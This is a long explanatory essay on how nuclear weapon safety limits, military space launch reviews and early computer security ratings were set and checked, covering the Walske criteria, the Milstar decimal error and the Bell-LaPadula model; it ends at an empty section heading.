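A typical requirement of the mid-1960s limited the probability of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a million but did not specify whether this was per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, the assistant to the secretary of defense for atomic energy, saw that the difference mattered. If the limit applied to each weapon and the country had about 10,000 weapons, the chance of at least one accidental explosion was about one in 100, which no official could defend. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million for each weapon in each accident.

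Walske settled the question in a letter of March 14, 1968, after consulting Sandia staff. He distinguished between normal environments, meaning the storage, handling and flight conditions in which a weapon must keep working, and abnormal environments, such as crashes and fires, in which it must stay safe but need not work. The limits apply to bombs before they receive the pre-arming signal and to missile warheads before launch. A companion letter of April 3 covered one-point safety.

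| Situation | Event | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal environments | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 1 billion per weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal environments | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 1 million per weapon, per exposure or accident |
| Detonation of the high explosive starting at any one point | Nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT | 1 in 1 million per such detonation |

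Walske's letter also set a general minimum standard for missile warheads, allowing each a 1-in-10,000 chance of detonating early between launch and its final arming signal. With 10,000 weapons, the normal-environment limit implies a chance of about 1 in 100,000 that any of them will ever explode by accident in ordinary service. Stevens thought this was probably politically acceptable. The limits therefore came from a judgment about tolerable risk, and nobody had measured whether existing weapons met them. Walske expected no increase in development time or cost, which suggests he thought compliance would be easy.

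One-point safety means that a weapon should produce almost no nuclear energy if the conventional explosive around its core starts detonating at a single point. In a proper firing, the explosive detonates in a controlled pattern that compresses the core evenly. If a bullet or fire sets off the explosive, the detonation is likely to start at a single point and compress the core unevenly. In its history of these changes, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) calls one-point safety perhaps the most important.

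The words "any one point" in the 1968 requirement closed a loophole by making the limit apply wherever the detonation starts. Stevens describes a case in which the estimated chance of a nuclear yield was about 1 in 1,000 if the detonation began at one particular spot. The chance of it beginning there was perhaps another 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the two gave the required one in a million. The abnormal-environment limit is similarly strict because it assumes the accident has already happened, so the rarity of bomber crashes does not help a weapon meet it.

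The premature-detonation limits, however, cover only component malfunctions when the weapon receives no input except specified signals, such as those for monitoring. They exclude much else, including the danger that results if a crew member sends a valid arming signal by mistake.

### Why tests cannot establish the limits

As with missile firings, *n* independent trials without a failure show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the remaining 5 percent, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testing the abnormal-environment limit this way would take three million trials without a failure, each a realistic crash or fire that destroys a weapon. Testing the limit of one in a billion per lifetime would require engineers to watch three billion weapons from assembly to retirement without a failure.

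There have been far too few real accidents to show whether weapons meet the Walske limit. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) counts 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons, none of which produced even a partial nuclear detonation. If these were 32 independent trials of the same design, the upper limit on the chance of a detonation per accident would be about 9 percent, which is about 90,000 times the Walske limit. The upper limit should be even higher, because many of the early accidents involved bombs without their cores, which could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

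Donnell argues that no number of destructive tests could cover all the possible accidents. Fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity can all occur in one accident, in any order, and engineers should assume the worst order.

Tests were still useful for finding flaws, because a few could discredit a design even though millions would not have been enough to approve one. Engineers had assumed, without technical evidence, that a fire would open soldered joints and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. When Sandia's new safety department began burning and crushing components in the late 1960s, it found that circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and impacts could force switches closed. The engineers kept the damaged parts in a room to show visiting officials.

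### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia's engineers responded by making safety depend on a few physical properties that they could understand and measure. They called the approach enhanced nuclear detonation safety.

*Isolation* means keeping energy away from the parts that could cause a nuclear explosion. Designers put those parts, such as the detonators, behind barriers that block electricity, in a space called an exclusion region. Lightning or a live aircraft cable may reach the outside of the barriers but should not deliver enough energy inside to fire the weapon.

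The barrier needs an opening to let an authorized firing signal through. A strong link guards that opening with a mechanical switch built to withstand an accident and to stay in its safe position if damage makes it fail.

*Incompatibility* means that the signal that opens a strong link should be unlike anything an accident could produce. In the 1960s, Robert Peurifoy, a manager at Sandia, proposed replacing the simple 28-volt signal with a distinctive pattern, now called the unique signal. The Sandia report *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons* describes its purpose as an "unambiguous communication of intent." If the pattern has 24 pulses, each of one of two kinds, a random sequence has about a 1-in-17-million chance of matching it. But stray electricity is seldom random. A frayed wire might deliver a steady voltage or a regular buzz, so designers also have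 to choose an irregular pattern. The pattern comes from the aircraft or missile crew and is not stored in the weapon. If a wrong signal arrives, the strong link locks permanently in the safe position.

*Inoperability* covers accidents severe enough to destroy the barrier or the strong link. Designers include a weak link, a component that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fails early and irreversibly. For example, if a strong link stays secure up to 600°C and a weak link contains a material that melts at 250°C, a spreading fire will make the weapon a dud well before the strong link can give way. The weak link must fail first, so designers must also make sure that flames on one side of the weapon cannot heat the strong link to 600°C while the weak link is still cool.

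Engineers therefore need to show only that the weak link always fails before isolation does, not predict every accident. Melting points and electrical conductivity are the same in a crash as in a laboratory, and engineers can check them on samples. Fault trees help them find the few features whose failure would matter most, and those features then get stricter control in manufacturing.

Designers meet the numerical limits by combining independent safety subsystems, whose failure probabilities multiply. Donnell writes that a weapon needs at least three such subsystems, usually two for abnormal environments and one for normal ones. Two that each fail once in 1,000 accidents would together meet the one-in-a-million limit. To show a 1-in-1,000 failure rate, engineers would need about 3,000 trials of each subsystem without a failure, which is a large but reasonable number.

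The weak point is the assumption that the subsystems fail independently, as Weaver acknowledges. As with the missile safeguards, even a small share of common-cause failures would put the combined risk far above the limit. Making each subsystem ten times better would not remove the problem, because meeting the limit would still require that shared causes account for no more than about 1 percent of failures. Shared causes are easy to imagine, since workers assemble strong links by hand, sometimes using microscopes and tweezers, and a faulty procedure could affect two at once. "One in a million" is therefore partly a judgment, not a measured frequency.

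### Sixteen years of argument over the older weapons

New designs could include strong and weak links, but thousands of older weapons without them remained in service. Most of what is publicly known about the effort to replace those weapons comes from Stevens, who took part in it, admired Peurifoy, and acknowledges that other interpretations are possible.

Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year, he had concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious risk and needed new safety systems. When his staff briefed Sandia's top managers in February 1974, some were indifferent and others opposed the idea. Two vice presidents argued that proposing the change would imply Sandia had made mistakes. They also argued that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones and that the money would be better spent on research.

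Glenn Fowler, the vice president over Peurifoy, sent the warning to the government in a letter that November. He recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon and replacing four others between 1975 and 1985. Until then, he wrote, aircraft should carry the older weapons on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons." Stevens says the response was mostly delay, in the form of requests for further study. Sandia staff kept giving their briefing on the burned components, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had heard it.

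The longest dispute concerned the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile that bombers carried on alert. In 1988, a review panel for the Energy Department concluded that attention to safety had waned and that the potential for an accident would stay "unacceptably high" until officials resolved the outstanding issues. In April 1989, Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, heard Peurifoy's briefing and offered to raise the matter with the secretary of energy. Peurifoy's superior at first refused to pay for his trip to the briefing that followed. In May 1990, the *Washington Post* reported that the Defense Department was keeping the missile on alert despite the laboratory directors' concerns. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missiles off the alert bombers in June, and a joint government study the next month found their safety inadequate.

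Also in June 1990, the House Armed Services Committee appointed three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the safety of the whole stockpile. The Drell panel reported in December that only half of the weapons had enhanced nuclear detonation safety, more than two decades after Sandia first recommended it. It described the removal of the SRAM-A as an immediate step to reduce the risk of an accident that could scatter plutonium or even produce a nuclear yield. Cheney had already made the removal permanent earlier that month. The report gave the public its first broad, unclassified account of how the government managed nuclear weapon safety.

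The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, argued in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the upgrades bought several orders of magnitude less safety per dollar than other federal safety spending. The record gave this argument some support, since accidents with nuclear weapons had killed few if any members of the public. But the comparison depends on expected deaths, and those depend mostly on the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion, which nobody could measure for the older weapons.

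### Sagan and the case for disciplined organizations

Even if the switches in nuclear weapons work, an organization may not be able to run the weapons safely for decades. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electric power. They found that some organizations ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. In these organizations, leaders put safety first, people and equipment backed each other up, junior staff could act on problems they noticed, and everyone trained constantly. On this view, nuclear weapons can be acceptably safe if the people in charge of them are disciplined enough.

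The political scientist Scott Sagan disputed this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces. He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and so tightly coupled that one failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Sagan added that organizations have conflicting goals and often learn badly because people who report a near miss may be blamed for it.

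He also argued that backups can create new dangers. The Air Force kept a B-52 near Thule, Greenland, partly to confirm whether an attack had destroyed the early-warning radar there. In January 1968, a B-52 on that mission, carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed and burned a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the accident for the start of a Soviet attack.

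Defenders of the record can point out that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident, as Rowan (2015) does in *A Perfect Record*. That fact cannot settle the dispute, because 32 accidents without a detonation are compatible with either a very safe system or good luck.

The behavior of engineers at Sandia National Laboratories is better evidence, and some of it supports the Berkeley researchers. The engineers looked for flaws without waiting for a disaster, and their redesign dealt with the causes. Sandia now says that assessors with separate funding and managers review each weapon throughout its life. At a 2012 workshop, most outside specialists were not greatly worried about the safety of existing warheads.

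The delays fit Sagan's account better, since an organization that reliably learned from its own engineers would not have needed outside pressure to act. In the 1960s, a Sandia engineer named Tom Brumleve pointed out in a memo called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety" that far more staff worked on assessing reliability than on assessing safety. Managers recalled the memo and kept only one copy on file. They then created the safety department, so they evidently took the criticism seriously. But the older weapons remained on alert for some sixteen years after Peurifoy's review, and the SRAM-A came off the bombers only after a senator's visit and a newspaper story.

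Better hardware reduces the need for discipline, but people can still bypass the safety features. The first bomb with enhanced nuclear detonation safety, the B61-5, went on alert in Europe under F-4 fighters, which were too old to send the unique signal in flight. The ground crew could have sent it during arming, but the Air Force chose to bypass the strong link when loading the bomb. The aircraft stood on alert with one of the bomb's two detonation safety features out of use. Stevens objected and used an old review procedure to bring the matter to more senior managers, though he suspected it had not gone high enough.

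## Independent technical review of space launches

Failed space launches, unlike accidental nuclear explosions, are common enough to count. The United States launched more than 777 missions from 1958 to the end of 1999, with a historical success rate of 94 to 95 percent, according to *Titan 4 failures blamed on engineering, workmanship* (1999), an Air Force release published by Spaceflight Now. Launches therefore offer a rare chance to examine whether independent review by a defense research center prevents failures.

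### Mission assurance, safety and quality control

Mission assurance is technical checking meant to make a mission succeed, while system safety is meant to prevent harm. If a rocket veers toward a town and an officer on the ground destroys it, the safety system has worked even though the mission has failed. A satellite stranded in a useless orbit hurts nobody, but it may leave commanders without communications for years. Engineers can use fault trees for both purposes, with "debris hits a town" at the top of one tree and "satellite misses its orbit" at the top of the other. The two aims overlap when a failure is expensive, since the military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, counts expensive losses as well as injuries.

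A contractor's own quality inspectors check that workers built the rocket according to the drawings and procedures, which does little to catch errors in the drawings. Mission assurance also covers the drawings, the calculations behind them and the software. A separate organization doing this work can question assumptions that the manufacturer's staff all share.

### What the Aerospace Corporation does before a launch

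The Aerospace Corporation has reviewed launches since 1960. It began with Project Mercury's Atlas rocket, which had failed twice and was supposed to carry astronauts. Ray Johnson, the company's vice president for launch operations, described the process to Congress in *Statement of Mr. Ray F. Johnson* (2003). The review can start while officials are still writing a rocket's requirements. The company's engineers then follow the hardware and software through design, manufacture, testing and assembly, reviewing thousands of components, procedures and test reports. Some work at the factories and the launch site.

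They also maintain their own computer models, such as those of structural loads and flight path, and compare the results with the contractor's. After the launch, they rerun these models with flight data they have collected and processed separately. They can then use any discrepancies in reviewing the next rocket.

For the Space Force's current launch program, Aerospace organizes the work in a Launch Verification Matrix. *LVM Confidence Factor* (Conley, 2024) lists about 500 tasks for validating a rocket's design and about 200 that recur with each mission. Each task has a depth of effort from 0 to 5. At level 5, Aerospace does a complete independent analysis. At level 3, it does a limited analysis that relies largely on the contractor's assumptions, and at level 2 it only reviews the contractor's documents. Level 0 means Aerospace has suspended the task.

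Engineers must also resolve each anomaly, or unexpected result, before launch. Johnson told Congress that those who want to fly must prove the rocket is fit, and that doubters don't have to prove it will fail. In 2001, for example, a navigation unit built for an Atlas rocket failed at the factory. It shared many components and much of its software with the unit on a Titan IV awaiting launch, and officials held the Titan for more testing even though its own unit had passed, Spaceflight Now reported. When a dispute has no clear technical answer, Aerospace assesses the risk of each option for the Air Force.

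The review ends with a letter to the Air Force on whether the rocket is ready, a practice dating from the late 1970s. Before the final readiness meeting, Aerospace's president hears from the company's own engineers and from a second independent team that reports to the Air Force commander. The commander then polls the president, the contractors and other officials, but the commander alone decides whether to launch.

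### Less oversight, then a run of failures

In the 1990s, the government cut back this kind of checking. The Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003) describes a policy called Total System Performance Responsibility, which gave industry responsibility for whole systems. Officials replaced "oversight," in which government engineers examined and directed a contractor's work, with "insight," in which they mainly watched it. The board concluded that cost had replaced mission success as program managers' main concern and that the government's engineering workforce had eroded.

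The Air Force took the same approach in planning its next rockets, the Delta IV and Atlas V. Their program office started with only 50 people. *Assured Access* (Spires, 2021), a history of Air Force launches, quotes the office's director, Richard McKinney, as saying that contractors who met three basic requirements could otherwise do "whatever the heck they wanted to."

The older Titan IV was going through a similar change. Leveson reports in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, citing the Air Force's accident investigation, that the Titan office had nobody working full time on the software for the rocket's Centaur upper stage. It had also cut Aerospace's support for monitoring that software by more than half since 1994. The office considered the software mature and stable and preferred to spend its resources on hardware.

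Three Titan IV missions in a row then failed:

- On August 12, 1998, a Titan IV exploded about 40 seconds after liftoff with an $800 million intelligence satellite. Investigators found that damaged insulation had probably let wires in the power supply short-circuit, according to SpaceDaily's *Titan Accident Report Released* (1999).
- On April 9, 1999, a $250 million missile-warning satellite ended up in a useless orbit because two stages did not separate properly. Energy Daily published the findings: technicians had wrapped a connector exactly as their instructions required, but design documents dating back to 1978 had left out what the connector needed in order to separate.
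- On April 30, 1999, a Milstar communications satellite worth about $800 million reached the wrong orbit after a software error. Its rocket had cost another $433 million.

The Air Force put the total loss at nearly $3 billion. Two commercial launches of the Delta III rocket failed in the same period. In The National Interest's *Space Force is Forgetting Recent History*, Whitten Peters, who ran the Air Force at the time, counts six failures in nine months, one more than the Air Force reported in its release.

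### How a misplaced decimal point reached orbit

The Milstar failure is the most informative because the error passed through so many checks. The Centaur's navigation unit measured how fast the stage was rolling, and a digital filter was supposed to remove the effect of fuel sloshing in the satellite. The mission did not need the filter. The satellite's manufacturer asked for it early in the program and later withdrew the request, but Lockheed Martin, which built the rocket, kept it for consistency.

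In early 1999, a Lockheed Martin software engineer was combining more than 700 constants into a file for the flight. The electronic file of filter constants was no longer at the location given in a 1997 memo, so the engineer started from another file and typed in five values by hand. The engineer entered one exponent as 0 instead of 1, so a filter constant that should have been −1.992476 became −0.1992476.

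A common type of filter with five constants shows how such a slip can erase a signal. For a steady roll, the filter multiplies the measured rate by

(b₀ + b₁ + b₂) / (1 + a₁ + a₂).

Suppose a₁ is −1.992476 and a₂ is 0.993. The denominator is then 0.000524, and designers would choose the other three constants to add up to the same number, so that a steady roll passes through unchanged. If a₁ becomes −0.1992476, the denominator rises to about 1.79 and the output falls to about 1/3,400 of the true rate, so the flight software would receive a roll rate near zero while the rocket was rolling.

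The software engineer's supervisor did not check the typed values. A control engineer responsible for the filter's design compared a printout with the memo. The two documents used different number formats, and the engineer missed the error and signed the form. Lockheed Martin's quality assurance staff checked only that the form had the right signatures. They had rated the constants as low risk because constants had caused no trouble on earlier launches.

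Other checks used the wrong constant only to compare it with itself, or did not use it at all:

| Check | Filter constant used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin's simulation of the software | Taken from the original design | Could not show the error |
| Analex's Cleveland office: review of the design | −1.992476 | Found the design correct |
| Analex's Denver office: simulation of the software | Default value | Could not show the error |
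| Analex's Denver office: comparison before and after format conversion | −0.1992476 both times | The numbers matched |
| Launch-day check of the gyroscopes | Default value | Passed |

Analex was hired to verify the software independently. Its Cleveland office had to confirm that the design would work, and its Denver office had to confirm that the software carried out the design. Neither had to confirm that the constants in the flight file were the ones the designers had chosen. The Denver office used default values for these constants because its engineers thought their simulation, which treated the rocket as a rigid body, could not test the filter properly. After the accident they learned that the real values would have exposed the error. Lockheed Martin's laboratory could also have run the real values, but its engineers had lost track of that capability during a series of corporate mergers.

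Denver based its comparison on a "truth baseline" that Lockheed Martin had produced from the signed form. The independent check therefore repeated the mistake it might otherwise have caught, a common-cause failure in the review process. Lockheed Martin and the government had both approved the plan. Leveson asks whether each organization monitoring the work, including Aerospace, assumed that another was watching the whole process.

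A week before launch, Lockheed Martin engineers at the launch site noticed that the roll readings were far too low, and one of them left a voice mail for the designers in Denver. The designers attributed the change to a new version of the flight file without asking to see the data. On launch day, another engineer noticed the low readings and ran the gyroscope check, which used default values. A third engineer saw the low readings but had nothing to compare them with.

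In flight, the software received a roll rate of about zero and sent the wrong corrections. The Centaur began to roll back and forth and then tumbled, and its thrusters used almost 85 percent of their propellant before the second engine burn. The Centaur left the satellite in an orbit between 549 and 3,347 miles high instead of 22,300 miles.

### The Broad Area Review and the record afterwards

In May 1999, Peters asked for a review of military launches. Larry Welch, a retired Air Force chief of staff, led what became known as the Broad Area Review. According to Johnson, the review traced the failures to a lack of disciplined systems engineering, made worse by a "premature dismantling" of government oversight. Aviation Week's *BAR cites 'going-out-of-business' attitude in space launch failures* also attributes them to standards slipping on the old rocket programs as the rockets neared retirement.

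The review made 19 recommendations. It called for contractors to correct the causes of the failures, for the government to make clear who was accountable for mission success, and for more engineering support and independent reviews. It also recommended closer oversight of the Delta IV and Atlas V, and test flights of both rockets before they carried important satellites. Aerospace developed its Launch Verification Matrix in response.

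The advice about test flights soon proved useful. The first Delta IV Heavy flew in December 2004 with a dummy satellite on board. Its engines shut down eight seconds early, and the satellite missed its intended orbit. Without that flight, the Air Force might have discovered the problem while launching a missile-warning satellite.

In April 2014, the Air Force reached 100 successful national security launches in a row, according to *Space Launch Renaissance* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2014). General William Shelton, then head of Air Force Space Command, attributed the recovery to the Broad Area Review and a return to older mission assurance practices.

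### Whether the reviews made the difference

If each launch had a 95 percent chance of success, the probability of 100 successes in a row would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain such a record if 95 percent is the right starting point. Under the rule used for missile firings, 100 launches without a failure support a failure rate below about 3 percent.

But the 95 percent figure includes many early, less reliable rockets, going back to 1958. If the rockets of the 1990s normally succeeded 98 percent of the time, 100 straight successes would happen by chance about 13 percent of the time. The count also excludes commercial, NASA and research launches, so the Delta IV Heavy's shortfall did not end the streak.

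The timing weakens Shelton's explanation too. According to SpaceDaily's *Air Force Titan Breaks Launch Jinx*, the next Titan IV launch succeeded while investigators were still studying the April failures. That was months before the review finished. Officials tend to order reviews after an unusually bad run, which would probably be followed by a better one anyway. An article in The Space Review notes that the Air Force also strengthened mission assurance after a cluster of launch failures in the 1980s, although nobody established a common cause.

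Other things changed at the same time. Boeing (1999) commissioned its own review of its rockets, and the journalist Graham Warwick reported that a Lockheed Martin team blamed an "inappropriate emphasis on cost." The Air Force moved to new rockets with simpler designs. McKinney credited much of their success to his small team's work on those designs, most of it done before the Broad Area Review began. If he is right, some of the improvement came from the "insight" approach that the review criticized.

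The causes of the three Titan failures provide more direct but mixed evidence. The flaw behind the April 9 failure dated from 1978, so years of the stricter oversight that reformers later cut had failed to catch it. The Milstar error is a better case for independent review, since several organizations could have caught it by testing the constants to be used in flight. But a larger staff would have helped only if someone had thought to run that particular test. Launches probably became more reliable after 1999, and Aerospace's reviews plausibly contributed, but the record cannot show how much.

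### Paying for review, and doing less of it

Spires writes that the added oversight substantially increased the cost of the new rockets. Oversight and heavier satellites both contributed to a 13 percent increase over the original 1998 baseline. Costs later rose much more, mainly because the commercial launch market collapsed, so the cost of mission assurance is hard to isolate.

Whether full review is worth the expense depends on what the rocket carries. Suppose it lowers the chance of failure from 5 percent to 2 percent. For a launch like Milstar's, with $1.23 billion at stake, it would save an average of about $37 million. With $150 million at stake, it would save an average of $4.5 million, possibly less than the review costs. These sums leave out the military harm of doing without a satellite, which is greater when there are only a few others like it than when there are dozens.

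Aerospace did a complete verification of SpaceX's Falcon 9 before the rocket first launched a GPS satellite in December 2018. That launch followed six years of work with the company, according to The Aerospace Corporation (2018). As launches became more frequent, Aerospace looked for tasks it could safely reduce. Under the method Conley describes, its engineers rate their confidence in the contractor on each recurring task, considering design management, margins, manufacturing processes, analytical tools, flight experience and testing. Aerospace and Space Force chief engineers must both approve the assessment. For Falcon rockets, they reviewed 177 tasks, reduced the effort on 115 and suspended four.

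Conley acknowledges that engineers who do less analysis may miss a new problem that affects many parts of the rocket, and may lose the skills to solve the hardest problems. Aerospace therefore plans to do the reduced tasks in more depth periodically. The method partly resembles the reasoning that failed in 1999, when the Titan office neglected software because it had caused no trouble. But flight experience is now only one of six considerations, and engineers must record the remaining gaps in their confidence and can restore the effort if conditions change.

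The Space Force also divides its launches into Lane 1, for missions that can accept more risk, and Lane 2, for the most demanding missions, which can accept little. Lane 1 has four tiers of mission assurance, according to Space Systems Command, the Space Force organization that buys launches. Tier 0 resembles a commercial launch licensed by the Federal Aviation Administration, while tiers 1 to 3 involve increasing government oversight. Rocket Lab and Stoke Space joined the Lane 1 program in March 2025. Impulse Space and Relativity followed in 2026, each with a $5 million order to assess its capabilities and plan its mission assurance, according to Space Systems Command's *Space Access Awards 2 Contracts to On-Ramp New Providers*. SpaceX received nine Lane 1 launches for $739 million, or about $82 million each, according to GovConWire's *SpaceX Secures $739M in USSF Task Orders*.

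Some analysts want the Space Force to accept more risk. The Mitchell Institute's *Launch The Fundamental Prerequisite for Space Superiority* (2024), for example, treats some failures as inevitable. Peters, writing in The National Interest, fears a repeat of the launch failures of 1998 and 1999. He objects to admitting a third, less experienced company to Lane 2 and to a proposed cap of $100 million a year on launch support for each Lane 2 company. The Titan failures are more relevant to the cap than to the third company, because Titan's builders had decades of experience and the failures followed years of pressure to cut costs.

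## Judging software by its design or by its maker's process

The engineers who reviewed the software for the Milstar launch missed a misplaced decimal point, even though they were checking only one flight. The Defense Department buys far more software than anyone could check that closely, so officials have wanted ratings that let a buyer rely on someone else's examination. Staff at the defense research centers helped create two such ratings. The Orange Book of 1983 graded the security of a finished product, while the Capability Maturity Model, from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), graded the organization that wrote the software.

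### Secret files on a shared computer

Until the 1960s, agencies protected classified data by running one job at a time on a computer in a locked vault. Then computers began to serve many people at once. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly flew unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally had to keep a mission secret. By 1970, it wanted to plan those missions on mainframes that people without security clearances also used.

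A Defense Department task force chaired by Willis Ware of RAND had been studying the problem since 1967. RAND published its findings as the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually known as the Ware report. The report was only partly RAND's work, because the task force's members came from government and several contractors. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that they concluded no existing technology could protect classified files from uncleared users of the same machine. Lipner worked on the problem at MITRE and later managed a secure-system project at a computer manufacturer.

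In 1972, the Air Force office responsible for new computer systems, which relied on MITRE for technical advice, convened a second panel. The panel's report, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost $100 million a year. It proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that would check every attempt to access information, resist tampering, and be small and simple enough to analyze and test completely.

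That last requirement made assurance possible. An operating system was too large to examine fully, so Roger Schell, an Air Force officer, proposed putting all the security checks into a small core called a security kernel. MITRE built a demonstration kernel with about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. Schell had little faith in the usual alternative, which was to hire experts to break into a system and then fix the holes they found. Serious attempts nearly always succeeded, even after expensive repairs, and a failed attempt might only mean that the experts lacked imagination.

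### The Bell-LaPadula model

To show that a kernel was secure, engineers needed an exact definition of "secure." David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE began to supply one in Bell and LaPadula (1973), *Secure Computer Systems*. In their model, each file has a classification level, each user has a clearance, and a program runs with the clearance of the person using it. The model has two main rules:

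- **No read up.** A program may read a file only if its user's clearance is at least as high as the file's level.
- **No write down.** While a program is reading one file, it may write to another only if the second file's level is at least as high as the first's.

Suppose Ana has a Secret clearance and Ben has none. A computer holds an Unclassified flight schedule, a Secret mission plan and a Top Secret list of agents. Ana can read the schedule and the plan but not the list. Ben can read only the schedule.

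Now suppose Ben gives Ana a calendar program that secretly copies any file she opens into the flight schedule. This is a Trojan horse, a program that does something harmful behind its useful function. The first rule does not stop the theft, because Ana is allowed to read the plan and the program runs with her clearance. The second rule does, because once the program has the Secret plan open, it cannot write to an Unclassified file. The same rule prevents Ana from moving even a harmless sentence from the plan to the schedule. Oddly, the two rules would let her add text to the agent list, which she is not allowed to read.

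The model's third rule requires a user to have explicit permission for each file, as well as a clearance. The computer is in a secure state if every access in progress obeys all three rules. Bell and LaPadula's "Basic Security Theorem" states that if a computer starts in a secure state, and no operation can take it from a secure state to an insecure one, it will always be secure. Engineers can therefore check each type of operation once instead of checking every sequence of operations that users might try.

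### Leaks the rules did not cover

Real systems needed exceptions. A program that sends documents to a printer has to handle Top Secret files and then Unclassified ones, which the second rule forbids. Designers had to exempt such "trusted" programs from it and find another basis for trusting them.

Information could also escape without anyone writing to a file. Most shared computers stop one user from changing a file while another is reading it. Ben's Trojan horse could open the flight schedule to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0. Ben would repeatedly try to edit the schedule and note which attempts failed. Engineers call this a *covert channel*. At ten signals a second and eight bits per character, leaking a 5,000-character mission plan would take a little over an hour. Engineers could slow covert channels, but removing all of them proved infeasible.

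Strict rules about classification levels also made systems hard to use. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls an earlier system called ADEPT-50, built by a nonprofit spun off from RAND. It gave each new file the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session, and restricted it to people entitled to see all of those files. Pentagon users often found that nobody else could open what they had just written. Lipner writes that the Naval Research Laboratory later tried the Bell-LaPadula rules in a military email system and found the system almost unusable.

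### System Z

John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory had a more basic objection. He had already argued in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* that the theorem was weak support for the model, because one could prove it for models that were obviously not secure. He then tested the definition itself in *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987), using an imaginary computer called System Z. System Z starts in a secure state and has only one operation. When a user asks for access to a file, it lowers every user and every file to the lowest level, records that the user has permission, and grants the request.

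If Ben asks for the list of agents, the list becomes Unclassified and he reads it. He has not read above his level, because the list is now at his level, and nobody can write to a lower level when all files share one level. Every state of System Z is therefore secure by the model's definition, and the theorem applies to the system, even though anyone can read everything.

McLean concluded that no definition based only on secure states could be adequate. A definition also had to restrict changes between states, for example by limiting who may lower a file's classification. Some defenders replied that the model implicitly included "tranquility," a rule against changing the level of a file in use. McLean answered that the standard 1976 version did not mention tranquility and that one of its example operations broke the rule.

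Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, replied that the model was only ever meant to capture three aspects of security. A designer who wanted to exclude System Z could add a tranquility rule, which the 1973 report had contained. He also argued that mass downgrading is sometimes desirable. For example, soldiers at a forward observation post might carry a computer that overwrites all its files when capture is imminent and then relabels the blank files Unclassified. Bell did not think the definition was wrong just because System Z conflicted with McLean's intuition.

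Bell was right that the theorem proves what it states, but his own example supports McLean's practical point. The soldiers' computer is safe because it erases the files before relabeling them, and Bell acknowledged that the model does not represent the erasure, so a proof based on the model alone cannot distinguish that computer from System Z. This mattered because the government's evaluation standard treated the model as more than a convenient abstraction. McLean quoted the 1983 edition as stating that the no-write-down rule "is sufficient to prevent the compromise of information by Trojan Horse attacks."

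### The Orange Book's classes

In the late 1970s, the Defense Department stopped trying to have secure operating systems built to order and decided to evaluate the ones that companies already sold. Grace Nibaldi of MITRE drafted a seven-level scale in 1979. A new computer security center at the National Security Agency (NSA) developed the idea into the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), first issued in August 1983 and known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. MITRE staff were among the main contributors, along with people from the NSA and industry.

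Another MITRE report had proposed letting developers choose requirements from a menu to suit each application. Schaefer, who was the center's chief scientist, writes that Schell argued successfully for a single scale. Purchasing officers knew how to write a specification but not how to compare security designs, so they needed to ask for a given class "or higher." The authors borrowed the labels from bond ratings.

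The table gives the main requirements, with Lipner's count of completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998.

| Class | What the product had to do | Main evidence | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; it had failed to reach a higher class | None | Not counted |
| C1 | Identify users and let them restrict access to their files | Security tests, manuals and a basic description of the design | 1 |
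| C2 | Also record security events and trace them to individuals | As for C1 | 32 |
| B1 | Also label files and enforce the rules on reading and writing | An informal model of the rules and an explanation of how the product meets them | 28 |
| B2 | Apply the rules throughout the system and address covert channels | A formal model, covert-channel analysis and strict control of design changes | 6 |
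| B3 | Separate security code from all other code | A convincing argument that the specification matches the model | 5 |
| A1 | Essentially the same as B3 | Formal proof, using approved software tools, that the design specification matches the model | 4 |

Only four of the 76 evaluations were at A1, and the total includes repeat evaluations of new versions.

Even A1 required proof only about the design. The drafts had included a class A2, which would have required proof that the code matched the design, but the final version omitted it as beyond the state of the art. In one early project, highly trained specialists verified two to six lines of code per working day. At that rate, one specialist would have needed roughly 33 to 100 years to verify a kernel of 50,000 statements, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

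Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built a leading program for checking proofs, called restricting proofs to designs a travesty of mathematical proof. Peter Neumann, a security researcher at SRI International, thought the restriction sensible. He argued that a flawed specification would make any proof about the code irrelevant, and that the code would have changed before anyone finished the proof. Both views have merit, but a proof about the design would have missed the Milstar error.

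### Long evaluations and few buyers

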